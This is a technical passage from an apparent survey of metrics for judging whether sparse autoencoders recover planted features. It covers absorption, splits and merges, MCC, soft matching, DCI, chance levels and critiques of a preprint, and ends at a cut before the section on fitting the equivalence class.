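Absorption keeps the general feature but stops it from firing wherever a specific one fires, as in the earlier example of "animal" (d1) and "dog" (d2). Suppose animals appear on 10% of data points and dogs on 4%, and both features fire with coefficient 1. The SAE's remainder feature, along d1, then fires on the 6% of points with other animals, and its absorbing feature, along (d1+d2)/√2, fires on dogs. The remainder feature has exactly the right direction, but its activation correlates only 0.76 with the coefficient of d1. The absorbing feature detects dogs perfectly,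 but its cosine with d2 is 0.71. Comparing directions therefore attributes the error to d2, while comparing activations attributes it to d1.

Hierarchies like this are common in benchmarks. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange 10,880 of the 16,384 planted features in trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent does. Absorption also occurs in SAEs for real language models. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured it in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and found more in wider and sparser SAEs.

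Plascencia formally defines splits and merges by direction. A planted feature is split if at least two learned features that ever fire have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with it. A learned feature is a merge if it lies within 0.05 of a positive combination of two planted features, each with a weight of at least 0.1, and has a cosine similarity of at most 0.9 with each of them. Only five of the 200 SAEs in that study had a split, and all five were among the 20 with twice as many learned features as planted ones.

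These definitions classify C as a split and D as a merge. They also count the absorbing feature and the sum animal + dog as merges, because both lie halfway between two planted directions. They do not distinguish exact copies from copies that take turns. An equal mixture of three perpendicular features does not count as a merge, because no combination of two planted features is close to it.

### Combining activations before correlating

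Many-to-one matching assigns a group of learned features to each planted feature, combines their activations and then correlates the result with the planted coefficient:

ẑᵢ = Σ over j in group i of wⱼ·zⱼ

many-to-one score = (1/m) · Σᵢ |corr(aᵢ, ẑᵢ)|

An empty group counts as 0. In C, the group for d1 contains both copies, and with weights of 1 their activations add up to a1 on every data point, so the correlation is 1, compared with 0.69 for one copy alone.

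The weights and groups need limits. If every planted feature can use every learned feature, E also scores 1, because subtracting its second activation from its first and dividing by √2 gives a1 exactly. Requiring non-negative weights prevents that subtraction, but d2 is still the sum of E's two mixtures divided by √2, so E would score 0.93.

A better limit is to let each learned feature belong to only one group. E then scores at most 0.854, because assigning both mixtures to d2 would leave none for d1. D scores 0.677, the same as under one-to-one matching. The rule also reveals absorption. If the absorbing feature could belong to the groups for both d1 and d2, both would score perfectly, because adding its rescaled activation to the remainder feature's activation recovers the coefficient of d1. With the rule, d1's group contains only the remainder feature, which has a correlation of 0.76.

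Group size also affects the score. A thousand narrow features that each fire on a small part of d1's occasions would together match d1 perfectly, though none would be a very useful detector alone. An experimenter can report how the score rises as the group grows. In C, the score is 0.69 with one copy and 1 with two. If d1 were split into ten equal copies, the score would be 0.30 with one copy and only 0.69 with five.

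*A is for Absorption* uses a similar curve to find splits in real SAEs. It trains a classifier on k learned features to detect the first letter of a word, and looks for a jump in the F1 score when k increases by one. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 only when both are 1.) Adding the second feature clearly raised F1 for the letter L but made little difference for N. In C, F1 rises from 0.67 with one copy of d1 to 1 with two. Exact copies would give no jump, because the second adds nothing to the first. Absorption also produces a jump, from 0.75 to 1 in the animal example, so the experimenter also has to check whether the added feature detects something more specific.

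The experimenter should choose groups and fit weights on one sample and compute the score on another, because both steps fit chance patterns in the data. A linear regression on k features unrelated to the target still explains, on average, k/(n − 1) of the target's variance in the n data points used for fitting. With 200 features and 1,001 points, that is 20%, or a correlation of about 0.45. On new points the correlation would be near zero.

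A very flexible combination can hide real differences even when it is scored on held-out data. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 vision models from known families, fitting each comparison on four fifths of the data and scoring it on the rest. Soft matching, which pairs individual units, separated the families by 3.59 standard deviations. Unrestricted linear maps separated them less well. Telling model families apart is a different task from recovering planted features, but E is a small example of the same weakness in unrestricted linear maps.

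### Soft matching

Soft matching avoids fitting weights by treating the comparison as a transport problem. Every planted feature starts with a mass of 1/m and every learned feature must receive a mass of 1/L, where L is the number of learned features. A planted feature may divide its mass among several learned ones. Khosla and Williams define the score as the highest average similarity that any such plan T can achieve:

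soft matching = max over T of Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ · sᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between planted feature i and learned feature j. The entries of T are non-negative, and each row sums to 1/m and each column to 1/L. If the two dictionaries have the same size, the score equals the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching, so the scores of A, B and E equal their direction MCC.

In C, each planted feature has a mass of 0.25 and each learned feature takes 0.20. The best plan is as follows.

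| | Copy 1 of d1 | Copy 2 of d1 | Learned d2 | Learned d3 | Learned d4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted d1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted d2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted d3 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Planted d4 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

All of d1's mass goes to its copies, but d2, d3 and d4 each have 0.05 left over, which has to go to the copies of d1 at a cosine of 0. The score is 0.25 + 3 × 0.20 = 0.85.

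In D, each learned feature receives a weight of 0.333. The plan sends 0.25 from d3 and 0.25 from d4 to their exact matches. The merged feature receives its full 0.333 from d1 and d2, at a cosine of 0.707. The remaining 0.167 from d1 and d2 adds nothing to the score, which is 0.5 + 0.333 × 0.707 = 0.74.

C is penalized for copying planted features unevenly. A dictionary with two copies of every planted feature would score 1, because each pair of copies would take exactly the mass of its planted feature. With ten copies of d1 and one of each other feature, the score would drop to 0.48.

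The same plan also gives a distance:

d = √(min over T of Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ · ‖fᵢ − gⱼ‖²)

For directions of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − score), so C is at a distance of 0.55 and D at 0.73. The distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, unlike the best-match score behind MMCS. So two SAEs that are each within 0.1 of the planted dictionary are at most 0.2 apart.

Chevallier and colleagues proposed this kind of distance for dictionaries in 2014. The threshold-free measure in their recovery experiment is a Wasserstein distance with equal masses and a distance between atoms of √(2(1 − |cos|)). They noted that the masses could instead depend on how often each atom occurs or how much it contributes to the signal's energy.

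### Choosing the masses

If the masses are proportional to firing frequency, C scores 1. Suppose d1 and d2 each fire on 10% of data points with coefficient 1, and the block fires on every point. The planted frequencies are 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 1, which add up to 2.2. In C, the two copies of d1 fire on 5% of points each, so the learned frequencies also add up to 2.2. Each copy has 0.05/2.2 = 0.023 of the total mass, so together they match d1's mass of 0.1/2.2 = 0.045.

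The same weights nearly hide the merge in D.

| Dictionary | Verdict from the generator | Many-to-one score | Soft matching, equal masses | Soft matching, frequency masses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reordered, rescaled) | correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (block rotated) | correct | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.73 |
| C (d1 split) | depends on the purpose | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| D (d1 and d2 merged) | wrong | 0.677 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
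| E (d1 and d2 rotated) | wrong | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.91 |

D's merged feature fires on 19% of points, so it has almost enough mass for both d1 and d2, and the two rare features carry only 9% of the planted mass. B is correct but has the lowest score in that column because the block it rotates always fires.

Weighting features by frequency is reasonable if the experimenter wants to know what share of all firings the dictionary describes well. It is wrong if rare features matter as much as common ones, for example because the SAE is meant to help monitor a rare behaviour. Firing probabilities in SynthSAEBench range from 0.4 to 0.0005 before the tree structure and correlations are applied, so the most common feature could count as much as 800 of the rarest. Frequency weights would also have inflated the scores of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained, most of which recovered little beyond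 the most common features.

Spurious firing distorts these weights too. Plascencia's SAEs fired at 10 to 28 times the planted density. A learned feature that responds faintly to half of the data would receive a large mass for meaningless activity. Suvorikova and colleagues weight each feature by its energy, the average of its squared activation, so faint firings count for little.

The weight that leaves a split feature unpenalised depends on how the copies divide its activity. The table shows the copies' masses, before dividing by the total, if d1 fires on 10% of points with coefficient 1.

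| | Firing frequency | Energy | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 unsplit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two copies that take turns | 0.05 + 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.05 |
| Two copies that each carry half of every firing | 0.10 + 0.10 | 0.025 + 0.025 | 0.05 + 0.05 |

Only mean activation gives the copies the right total in both cases, if all directions have length 1, but it still gives rare features little weight. To make rare features count fully, an experimenter can keep a mass of 1/m for every planted feature, assign each learned feature to its closest planted feature, and divide each planted feature's mass among the learned features assigned to it. Under this rule, C scores 1 and D scores 0.677.

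The choice of masses can change a study's conclusion. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on a very small language model, differing only in their random starting points, and compared them in pairs on stories about animals and stories about families. The SAEs agreed slightly less on the family stories. Using the same similarities, this difference was 15 times its standard error with energy weights but only 1.5 times with equal weights.

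In larger SAEs, the least energetic features held about 10% of the energy but accounted for 28–40% of the transport cost. Weighting features by energy reduces the influence of such features on the score but doesn't remove it.

Weights based on use also do not solve the problem of split activations. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that when only one copy is active at a time, the plan gives each copy its share of the planted feature's energy, but the copy's similarity to the planted feature is only the square root of that share. In C, this similarity is 0.71 for each of the two copies. Although the plan matches d1 to both, d1 contributes 0.71 instead of 1 because soft matching averages the similarities of pairs and never adds the copies' activations together. Crediting the two copies as a joint detector requires many-to-one matching.

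### Separate numbers for splits and merges

An experimenter can count splits and merges separately instead of using a single score. The uniqueness score in SynthSAEBench counts the distinct best matches of the learned features. It is 0.8 for C and 1 for D, so it shows the split but doesn't show the merge. Counting the distinct best matches of the planted features does show the merge. The four planted features have three distinct best matches in D, which gives 0.75, and four in C, which gives 1.

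Neither count depends on how good the matches are. If 4,096 random directions each had a random best match among 16,384 planted features, their uniqueness would be about 0.88. The count is therefore informative only alongside a score for match quality. For real SAEs, which have no planted features, *C²R* (2026) similarly reports the largest cosine between learned directions as a sign of redundancy, alongside separate measures of splitting and absorption.

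In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) train a regression to predict each planted coefficient from all the learned activations, not just the best match, and record how important each activation is to each prediction. With linear regression, the importance Rᵢⱼ of learned feature j for planted feature i is the absolute value of its weight, after scaling all variables to variance 1. Their framework, known as DCI, has three scores.

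Disentanglement measures whether a learned feature helps to predict only one planted feature:

disentanglement of j = 1 + Σᵢ pᵢⱼ · log_m(pᵢⱼ), where pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rₖⱼ

Completeness measures whether a planted feature depends on only one learned feature:

completeness of i = 1 + Σⱼ qᵢⱼ · log_L(qᵢⱼ), where qᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Disentanglement and completeness are both 1 when all the importance falls on one feature and 0 when it is spread evenly across features. Overall disentanglement is the average of the learned features' scores, weighted by their total importance, so inactive features don't count. Informativeness, the third score, is the prediction error.

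In C, every learned feature predicts only one planted feature, so disentanglement is 1. The two copies are equally important for d1, so d1's completeness is 1 − log₅2 = 0.57, which lowers the average to 0.89. In D, the merged feature is equally important for d1 and d2. Its disentanglement is 1 − log₄2 = 0.5, and the weighted average is 0.79. Completeness is 1 because a single learned feature predicts each planted one, but the merged feature explains only half the variance of d1 and d2. A reader who saw completeness without the prediction error could easily think D had captured both.

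Completeness penalizes splitting less in larger dictionaries because the base of the logarithm is the number of learned features. The split that gives d1 a completeness of 0.57 in C would give it 0.92 in a dictionary of 4,096 features. Reporting 2 to the power of the entropy in bits avoids this. This gives the effective number of learned features per planted feature, which is 2 for d1 in a dictionary of any size. Exact copies are still hard to score, because a linear regression can divide the weight between identical activations in any way without changing its predictions.

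The regression method also affects the scores. Eastwood and Williams tested four models on images of a teapot whose position and colour they controlled. Principal component analysis scored 0.29 for disentanglement with a sparse linear regression and 0.50 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Even the best model needed three learned variables for the teapot's horizontal angle. That angle runs around a circle, which one ordinary variable cannot represent without a break, so low completeness there doesn't mean the model split the feature needlessly.

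B and E also tie under DCI, with a disentanglement of 0.71 and a completeness of 0.75. Eastwood and Williams warn that both measures are invalid for factors that the data determine only up to rotation, and that only informativeness still applies.

Researchers who trace neurons through three-dimensional brain images have a similar pair of measures. They give every voxel, a three-dimensional pixel, one label for its true neuron and one for the segment that an algorithm assigned to it. *Machine learning of hierarchical clustering to segment 2D and 3D images* (2013) explains the variation of information, which adds two conditional entropies:

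VI = H(segment | neuron) + H(neuron | segment)

The first term measures how much information about a voxel's segment is still missing once its neuron is known. This term grows when the algorithm splits neurons, and the second grows when it merges them. If the algorithm splits every neuron into two equal fragments and merges nothing, the sum is 1 bit.

In *Learning and Segmenting Dense Voxel Embeddings for 3D Neuron Reconstruction* (2019), a step that rejoined fragments cut the split term from 0.1025 to 0.0276 but raised the merge term slightly, from 0.0163 to 0.0194. Reporting only the total would have hidden this increase. *An Error Detection and Correction Framework for Connectomics* (2017) also computes both terms for each neuron, so a researcher can find which neurons were reconstructed incorrectly.

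For C and D, we compute these entropies using only data points where exactly one of d1 and d2 fires, and we ignore the block. In C, knowing that d1 fired leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which copy responded. Averaged over d1 and d2, the split term is 0.5 and the merge term is 0. In D, the split term is 0 and the merge term is 1, because we can't tell from the merged feature which planted feature fired.

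This does not work on realistic data, because a voxel belongs to one neuron but a data point can contain many features. In SynthSAEBench, 34 planted features fire on an average data point, so hardly any points would have a single label. A transport plan avoids this problem because it divides each feature's mass into shares even when features fire together. The experimenter can compute the two entropies from those shares. A planted feature is split if its mass goes to several learned features, and planted features are merged if their mass goes to the same learned feature.

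Absorption leaves both traces. In the animal example, the planted energies are 0.10 for d1 and 0.04 for d2, and the learned energies are 0.06 for the remainder feature and 0.08 for the absorbing feature. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, when activations determine the similarities, the best plan sends 60% of d1's mass to the remainder feature, and the other 40% and all of d2's mass to the absorbing feature. The 40% is exactly the share of d1's energy that was absorbed. The entropy is 0.97 bits for d1 and 1 bit for the absorbing feature. Masses based on firing frequency would put the absorbed share at 16%.

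The proof covers these four features in isolation. In a full dictionary, the same mass can also be matched to other features, and the mass of a planted feature that the SAE missed entirely must still be assigned to some SAE features, which can look like a split. Suvorikova and colleagues also report how much of a feature's mass goes to partners above a chosen similarity. Computing the entropies from that part alone, and reporting the rest as unmatched, prevents missed features from being scored as split.

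## When do the scores report recovery that did not happen, or miss recovery that did?

A trained SAE can score low because it missed the planted features or because the score is inaccurate. Joshi and colleagues removed the first possibility by writing their encoders by hand. Each encoder was a known formula applied to the planted factors, so they knew in advance how good its recovery was, and any score that disagreed was wrong. A false positive is a high score for an encoder outside the equivalence class, and a false negative is a low score for an encoder inside it.

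A typical run used 1,000 data points, five planted factors and five random seeds. The factors were independent, correlated, or functions of one another. The encoders copied the factors, mixed them, dropped some, spread them over several learned features, or returned random numbers.

MCC gets most of the attention because researchers use it most. Joshi and colleagues surveyed 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, which tries to recover the causes behind observed data. MCC was the main measure in 25 of them, R² in nine and DCI in two. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses MCC to test the recovery of single factors, and uses R² after alignment to test the recovery of subspaces.

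### Four requirements

Joshi and colleagues set four requirements for a recovery score. The table shows how they judged activation MCC, R² from predicting the factors, and the disentanglement part of DCI.

| Requirement | MCC | R² | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a fixed encoder, the score does not depend on how strongly the planted factors correlate | no | yes | partly |
| The score is 1 if the encoder recovers every independently varying factor, and below 1 if it misses one | no | partly | partly |
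| An encoder with more learned features than factors scores the same as one without the surplus, if both recover the same factors up to the same class | no | no | no |
| An encoder with no information about the factors scores about 0 | no | yes | partly |

An experimenter who needs one detector per feature has good reason to reject the third of the four, which requires dictionary C to score as well as the planted basis.

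R² does best in the table, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. But it meets the first requirement only because it equals 1 for every invertible linear mixture, including dictionary E, regardless of the correlation.

### Correlated factors make mixtures look pure

Joshi and colleagues derive a formula for what correlation does to MCC. Take three planted factors with variance 1. The encoder recovers the first one perfectly. The other two have correlation ρ, and the encoder adds a share ε of each to the other:

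z2 = a2 + ε·a3

z3 = ε·a2 + a3

The covariance of a2 with z2 is 1 + ερ, and the variance of z2 is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. The third factor gives the same values by symmetry, so

MCC = ⅓ · (1 + 2(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ))

With ε = 0.8, the same encoder has an MCC of 0.85 when the two factors are uncorrelated, 0.93 when their correlation ρ is 0.5 and 0.99 when it is 0.9. As ρ becomes more negative, MCC first falls, to 0.73 at ρ = −0.8, and then rises towards 1.

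An encoder that destroys information can score almost as well. If z2 and z3 both equal a2 + a3, nobody can recover a2 and a3 from them. Yet MCC is still 0.80 when the two factors are uncorrelated and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.9.

In their experiments with more factors, Joshi and colleagues gave every pair the same correlation. The gap between the scores of a perfect encoder and a mixed one shrank as the correlation rose, and more factors made this worse. DCI still distinguished the two encoders, but it gave the mixed one a score near zero, which an encoder that had lost the factors would also get.

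They state as a general result that MCC approaches 1 for mixed encoders as the correlation approaches 1 or −1, but there are exceptions, including dictionary E. Suppose the coefficients of d1 and d2 had equal variance and correlation ρ. E's sum feature would correlate √((1 + ρ)/2) with each of them, and its difference feature only √((1 − ρ)/2). At ρ = 0.9 these values are 0.97 and 0.22, so E's MCC would fall from 0.854 to 0.80. If E rotated the two features by 20 degrees instead of 45, neither learned feature would be an exact difference, and MCC would approach 1 as claimed. Correlation can therefore raise or lower MCC, depending on the mixture.

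When two factors correlate at 0.9, a mixture of them predicts each one well, so a score of 0.99 is correct as a measure of prediction. That is enough if the experimenter only wants a predictor for data of the same kind. But the score does not show that the method separated the factors, and papers on identifiability report MCC to support that conclusion.

An experimenter who wrote the generator can correct for this by training the method on correlated data, then computing MCC on a second generated dataset in which the factors are independent. The encoder with ε = 0.8 would then score 0.85 however strongly the training factors were correlated. This assumes that the encoder behaves the same way on the new data, which is true of a fixed linear map but less certain for an SAE with thresholds.

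### Missing, spread and surplus features

When an encoder dropped factors, MCC stayed at 1 but R² fell. When the factors were independent, R² fell in proportion to the number dropped, so an encoder that kept five of ten factors had an R² of about 0.5.

Correlation weakens that result too, because the remaining factors partly predict the missing ones. If every pair of ten factors has correlation 0.5, any five explain 42% of the variance of each of the others, so an encoder that keeps only five has an average R² of 0.71 instead of 0.5. Whether this is a false positive again depends on what the score is meant to measure, because the encoder does carry that much information about the missing factors.

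An encoder loses no information by omitting a factor that the others determine. When one of the ten factors was the cube of another, an encoder that left out the cube still had an R² near 1, as it should. When one factor was a function of two others, as voltage is the product of current and resistance, leaving it out lowered R² as much as leaving out an independent factor. This is a false negative, though probably not every way of computing R² would produce it. A linear regression explains none of the variance of a product of two independent, mean-zero factors, but a regression that includes products of the activations would predict it exactly.

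MCC can miss recovery when an encoder has more learned features than factors. Spreading each factor over ten learned features lowered MCC to about 0.65, because each feature covered only one interval of the factor's range, while DCI stayed near 1. The ten features together still determined the factor completely, so the low MCC is a false negative if a factor split across several features counts as recovered.

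DCI wrongly gave high scores to mixtures when there were many more learned features than factors. Every learned feature was a different linear combination of all five factors, so the score should have been low however many features there were. It was about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many learned features as factors and about 0.80 with ten times as many. A likely reason is that a large set of random mixtures contains some that are close to a single factor by chance. With five factors, the closest of eight random mixtures typically has a cosine of about 0.75 with a given factor, and the closest of 50 has a cosine of about 0.90. A regression that favours few inputs can select those near matches and ignore the rest.

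MCC is too low when a wide dictionary spreads factors across several features without mixing them, and DCI is too high when it mixes them. Only exact scaled copies left all the scores unchanged at every width.

DCI also fell below 1 for a perfect encoder when one factor was the cube of another. A flexible regression can predict either factor from either learned feature, so it may divide the importance between the two features. An equal split gives a disentanglement score of 0.83 with five factors and 0.98 with 20. Joshi and colleagues also found that the dip shrank with more factors, and that more data did not remove it.

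### Contradictions in the preprint

The study appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, and its abstract draws the same conclusions as the preprint. The preprint contradicts itself on several points that affect how much readers can rely on it.

The most important problem is that Joshi and colleagues measure mixing by the condition number, which doesn't detect mixing caused by rotation. To make a mixed encoder, they rotate the factors at random, stretch the axes by unequal amounts, and rotate again. The condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest, and they say that a value of 1 means no mixing. But if all the stretches are equal, the two rotations still combine into a random rotation, which mixes the factors. Dictionary E has a condition number of 1 and mixes d1 and d2 in equal parts, which is more even mixing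 than in the encoder with ε = 0.8, whose condition number is 9.

This undermines one criticism of MCC. Joshi and colleagues varied correlation and condition number together, found that MCC responded to correlation but hardly to condition number, and counted both results against it. But a score for mixing need not follow the condition number, so only the response to correlation is a fault. The formula with ε is unaffected, because ε does measure mixing.

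The preprint also gives two descriptions of R². Its list of metrics defines R² by a linear regression, but its appendix on random encoders describes a cross-validated nonlinear one. Several of the results could depend on which was used. R² fell sharply for an encoder that returned nonlinear functions of the factors, and it did not detect the redundancy of a product. Both outcomes would follow from a linear regression but should not occur with a good nonlinear one. The main text reports an R² of about 1 for a perfect encoder when one factor is a function of another, but according to a figure caption in the appendix, R² penalises this encoder.

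When an encoder drops independent factors, DCI disentanglement can fall or stay at 1, depending on the regression software. One caption describes a steady decline, but the appendix proves that the score stays at 1, because a factor that no learned feature predicts gets no importance and so no weight in the average. Some regression tools, however, rescale the importances to add up to 1 for every factor, even one they cannot predict. Suppose an encoder keeps five of ten factors and the importance for each missing factor spreads evenly over the five learned features. Disentanglement is then 0.35 with rescaled importances and 1 without rescaling. A paper that reports DCI should therefore include the regression method and how it scales importances.

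The appendix also mistakenly states that a normally distributed factor and its cube are uncorrelated, when their correlation is 0.77. Its conclusion that a linear regression gives a perfect encoder a disentanglement of 1 is still right, because each factor has a learned feature that predicts it exactly.

None of this affects MCC's false positives under correlation and omission, which you can confirm in a few lines of algebra. The comparisons between R² and DCI are less certain.

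### What random directions score

A dictionary with no information about the planted features still contains some directions close to them. If a learned direction is picked at random in d dimensions, its mean squared cosine with a given planted direction is 1/d, because its squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1 and all have the same mean. In 100 dimensions, a typical cosine is therefore about 0.1 in size.

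Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove that such angles follow a normal distribution around 90 degrees as the dimension grows. The fit is already close in five dimensions. The cosines then have a standard deviation of about 1/√d, and the probability that one of them exceeds c falls roughly as e^(−dc²/2). Among m random directions, we expect about one above c when

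m · e^(−dc²/2) = 1

and solving for c gives the cosine of the best match:

c ≈ √(2 ln m / d)

Cai and colleagues' result for the closest pair among n random directions agrees with this. They find a squared cosine near 4 ln n / d, which is about 2/d times the logarithm of the number of pairs, since n directions form about n²/2 pairs and ln(n²/2) is close to 2 ln n.

For the generator of Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 learned features in 100 dimensions, the formula gives 0.40, slightly above the more exact value of about 0.35. For 4,096 learned features in 768 dimensions, the size that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for SynthSAEBench, it gives 0.15. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes that benchmark's planted directions as random unit vectors, so the calculation suits it. Direction MCC has nearly the same chance level there as MMCS, because with so many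 features to choose from, two rarely have the same best match.

Chance levels are much higher when there are few dimensions. In the running example, four random directions would have an average MMCS of 0.71 with absolute cosines, so the scores of 0.854 for B and E are only halfway between chance and 1.

Chance matches hardly affect a count of features above a threshold. In the simpler of Korznikov and colleagues' two settings, only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a cosine above 0.8 with any learned feature of the BatchTopK SAE, which keeps a fixed average number of activations per data point. In 100 dimensions, the probability that any of ten million random pairs reaches 0.8 is below 10⁻¹⁵, so the three matches are not due to chance. The MMCS of that SAE, however, would be about 0.35 even if all its other directions were random, which a reader could mistake for partial recovery.

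### Tolerance raises the chance level

Every change of basis that a score allows gives a random dictionary another way to match the planted features. The table shows typical scores for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions.

| What the score ignores | Typical score of random directions |
|---|---|
| nothing (each planted feature has one fixed partner) | 0 |
| sign | 0.08 |
| sign and order | 0.36 |
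| sign, order and rotation within a plane | 0.40 |
| sign, order and rotation within a ten-dimensional block | 0.55 |
| every change of basis in the whole space | 1 |

The last three rows use the length of a learned direction's projection onto the planted subspace. For a k-dimensional block in a d-dimensional space, the mean squared length of a random unit direction's projection is k/d, because each of the block's k axes contributes 1/d. In 100 dimensions, that is 0.01 for one feature and 0.1 for a ten-dimensional block. When k equals d, the length is always 1, which is why comparing whole spans gave every dictionary a perfect score.

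Principal angles follow the same rule. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the mean squared cosine is k/d. Chevallier and colleagues compared ten-dimensional subspaces in 20 dimensions, where this mean is ½. Their score is 1 minus the ratio of the chordal distance to its maximum, so unrelated subspaces score 1 − √(1 − ½), or about 29%.

A projection of 0.55 is therefore unremarkable for a ten-dimensional block in this space but well above chance for a single feature. An experimenter who averages blocks and single features into one score should compute the chance level separately for each block size. Otherwise, features from a generator with larger blocks will seem easier to recover.

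### Noise in a limited sample

A correlation is a cosine between two lists with one entry per data point, so the same argument applies to activations, with the number of data points n in place of the dimension:

best chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln m / n)

Joshi and colleagues use this formula, citing *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (Cai and Jiang, 2011), which derives how the largest correlation in a sample of unrelated variables behaves. Unlike the chance level for directions, the chance level for correlations shrinks as the experimenter generates more data.

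Joshi and colleagues then measured the MCC of encoders that returned pure noise. With equal numbers of factors and learned features, and twice as many data points, they report an MCC of 0.83, while the formula gives 0.48. They attribute the gap to the small number of features and to the heavier tails of correlations in small samples.

Neither explanation works. The values listed for the formula correspond to ten learned features, for which we can calculate the average best match directly if we assume normally distributed factors. One-to-one matching cannot give a higher average, because it can only prevent a factor from taking its best match.

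| Data points | Formula | Highest possible average for noise | Reported MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The formula gives a slightly high value for ten features. A correlation can never exceed 1, so small samples do not give it heavier tails; the heavy-tailed quantity is a transformed correlation used in significance tests. Increasing the numbers of features and data points in the same proportion would only lower the chance level. The reported values are about twice what ordinary MCC can give for noise, so they probably come from an error or a different calculation. The warning is still sound, because an average of 0.4 for pure noise is bad enough.

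The same check casts doubt on their rule that MCC is unreliable whenever there are more than a tenth as many learned features as data points. The formula depends on n and the logarithm of m, not on m/n. It gives 0.21 for 10 features and 100 points, but 0.04 for 1,000 features and 10,000 points, although the ratio is the same. The rule rightly flags a comparison of 4,096 neurons on 300 sentences, where the formula gives 0.24, but it would needlessly exclude an SAE with 4,096 features scored on 10,000 points.

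For sparse features, however, 10,000 points can be too few. The rarest planted features in SynthSAEBench fire with a probability of 0.0005, or about five times in 10,000 points. Suppose an SAE has 4,096 learned features that each fire on five random points. About ten of them will share a point with the planted feature by chance, and one shared firing out of five gives a correlation of 0.20, five times the formula's value. The experimenter should therefore count firings rather than points, and keep generating data until even the rarest feature has fired often enough.

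A score can also be stable and still inflated. Joshi and colleagues found that MCC settled by about 100 data points in most of their tests, while DCI needed about 500. A settled score varies little between samples, but its chance level may still be high.

### Measuring and removing chance

Formulas for chance levels assume random directions or well-behaved noise, and real dictionaries satisfy neither assumption. Joshi and colleagues recommend the safer course of scoring a null baseline, which is an encoder with the same numbers of learned features, factors and data points but no information about the factors.

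To get a good null for activations, the experimenter can shuffle the learned activations across data points, keeping each point's activations together, and compute the score again. Each point's planted coefficients are then compared with the learned activations from another point. Shuffling preserves every learned feature's firing rate and every correlation between learned features, so it would reproduce the chance level of 0.20 for rare features, which normally distributed noise would miss.

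For directions, the equivalent is to apply one random rotation to the entire learned dictionary. This preserves the angles between learned features, so duplicates and clusters remain, but it breaks their relation to the planted features. Repeating either procedure many times gives a range of scores as well as an average.

These nulls give the score expected when the activations carry no information about the planted features. An untrained encoder sets a higher baseline because its activations depend on the data. If the four features of the running example had uncorrelated coefficients of equal variance, the correlation between a random direction's activation and each coefficient would equal the cosine of the angle between that direction and the feature. Matching each coefficient with the best of four random directions would then give an average score of 0.71, regardless of the number of data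 points. A score above the shuffled baseline therefore shows that the activations carry information about the planted features, but the score must exceed the untrained baseline to show that training helped to separate them.

Choosing the pairs on one part of the data and computing the correlations on the other removes much of the luck from MCC. Pacchiardi and Dutta (2022) do this in *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference*, both for MCC and for a version that first fits a linear map between the two sets being compared.

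Chance still raises the score if the experimenter takes absolute values in the second part. With ten points there, unrelated lists have an average absolute correlation of 0.27. If the experimenter also fixes each pair's sign in the first part, and then averages the signed correlations in the second, the expected score for noise is zero.

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) reports MCC on data held out from training, which prevents a model from scoring well by memorising its training points. But if matching and scoring use the same held-out points, pairs that correlate by chance still inflate the score.

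A comparison of directions has no second sample to hold out, so the experimenter has to correct the score afterwards. The usual way is to rescale it so that chance becomes 0 and perfect recovery stays at 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose an SAE recovers 8% of 3,200 planted features exactly, and its best matches for the rest are at the chance level of 0.35. Its MMCS is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.35 = 0.40, and its corrected score is 0.08. The corrected score equals the share of features recovered because each feature is either fully found or fully missed. An SAE whose best match for every feature had a cosine of 0.40 would get the same corrected score without having found any of them.

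The correction can change which of two dictionaries ranks higher only if their chance levels differ, as they can when the dictionaries differ in size. In 100 dimensions, the chance level with absolute cosines is about 0.27 for 100 learned features and 0.36 for 3,200. The correction would then lower the smaller dictionary's score from 0.45 to 0.25 and the larger one's from 0.48 to 0.19, reversing their ranking.

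Correcting for chance cannot fix a score that allows the wrong changes of basis. Dictionaries B and E, one correct and one wrong, both have an MMCS of 0.854. Correcting for a chance level of 0.71 lowers both scores to 0.50, so the two are still tied.

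## How is a score built to fit a given equivalence class?

Correcting for chance leaves dictionaries B and E tied because MMCS penalises a rotation equally in either plane. To separate them, the experimenter has to build the equivalence class into the score. The experimenter can search the class for the version of the learned dictionary that best fits the planted one, or compare only quantities that stay the same under every admissible change. A third option is to predict each planted coefficient using only the learned features that the class permits.

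### Searching the class for the best fit

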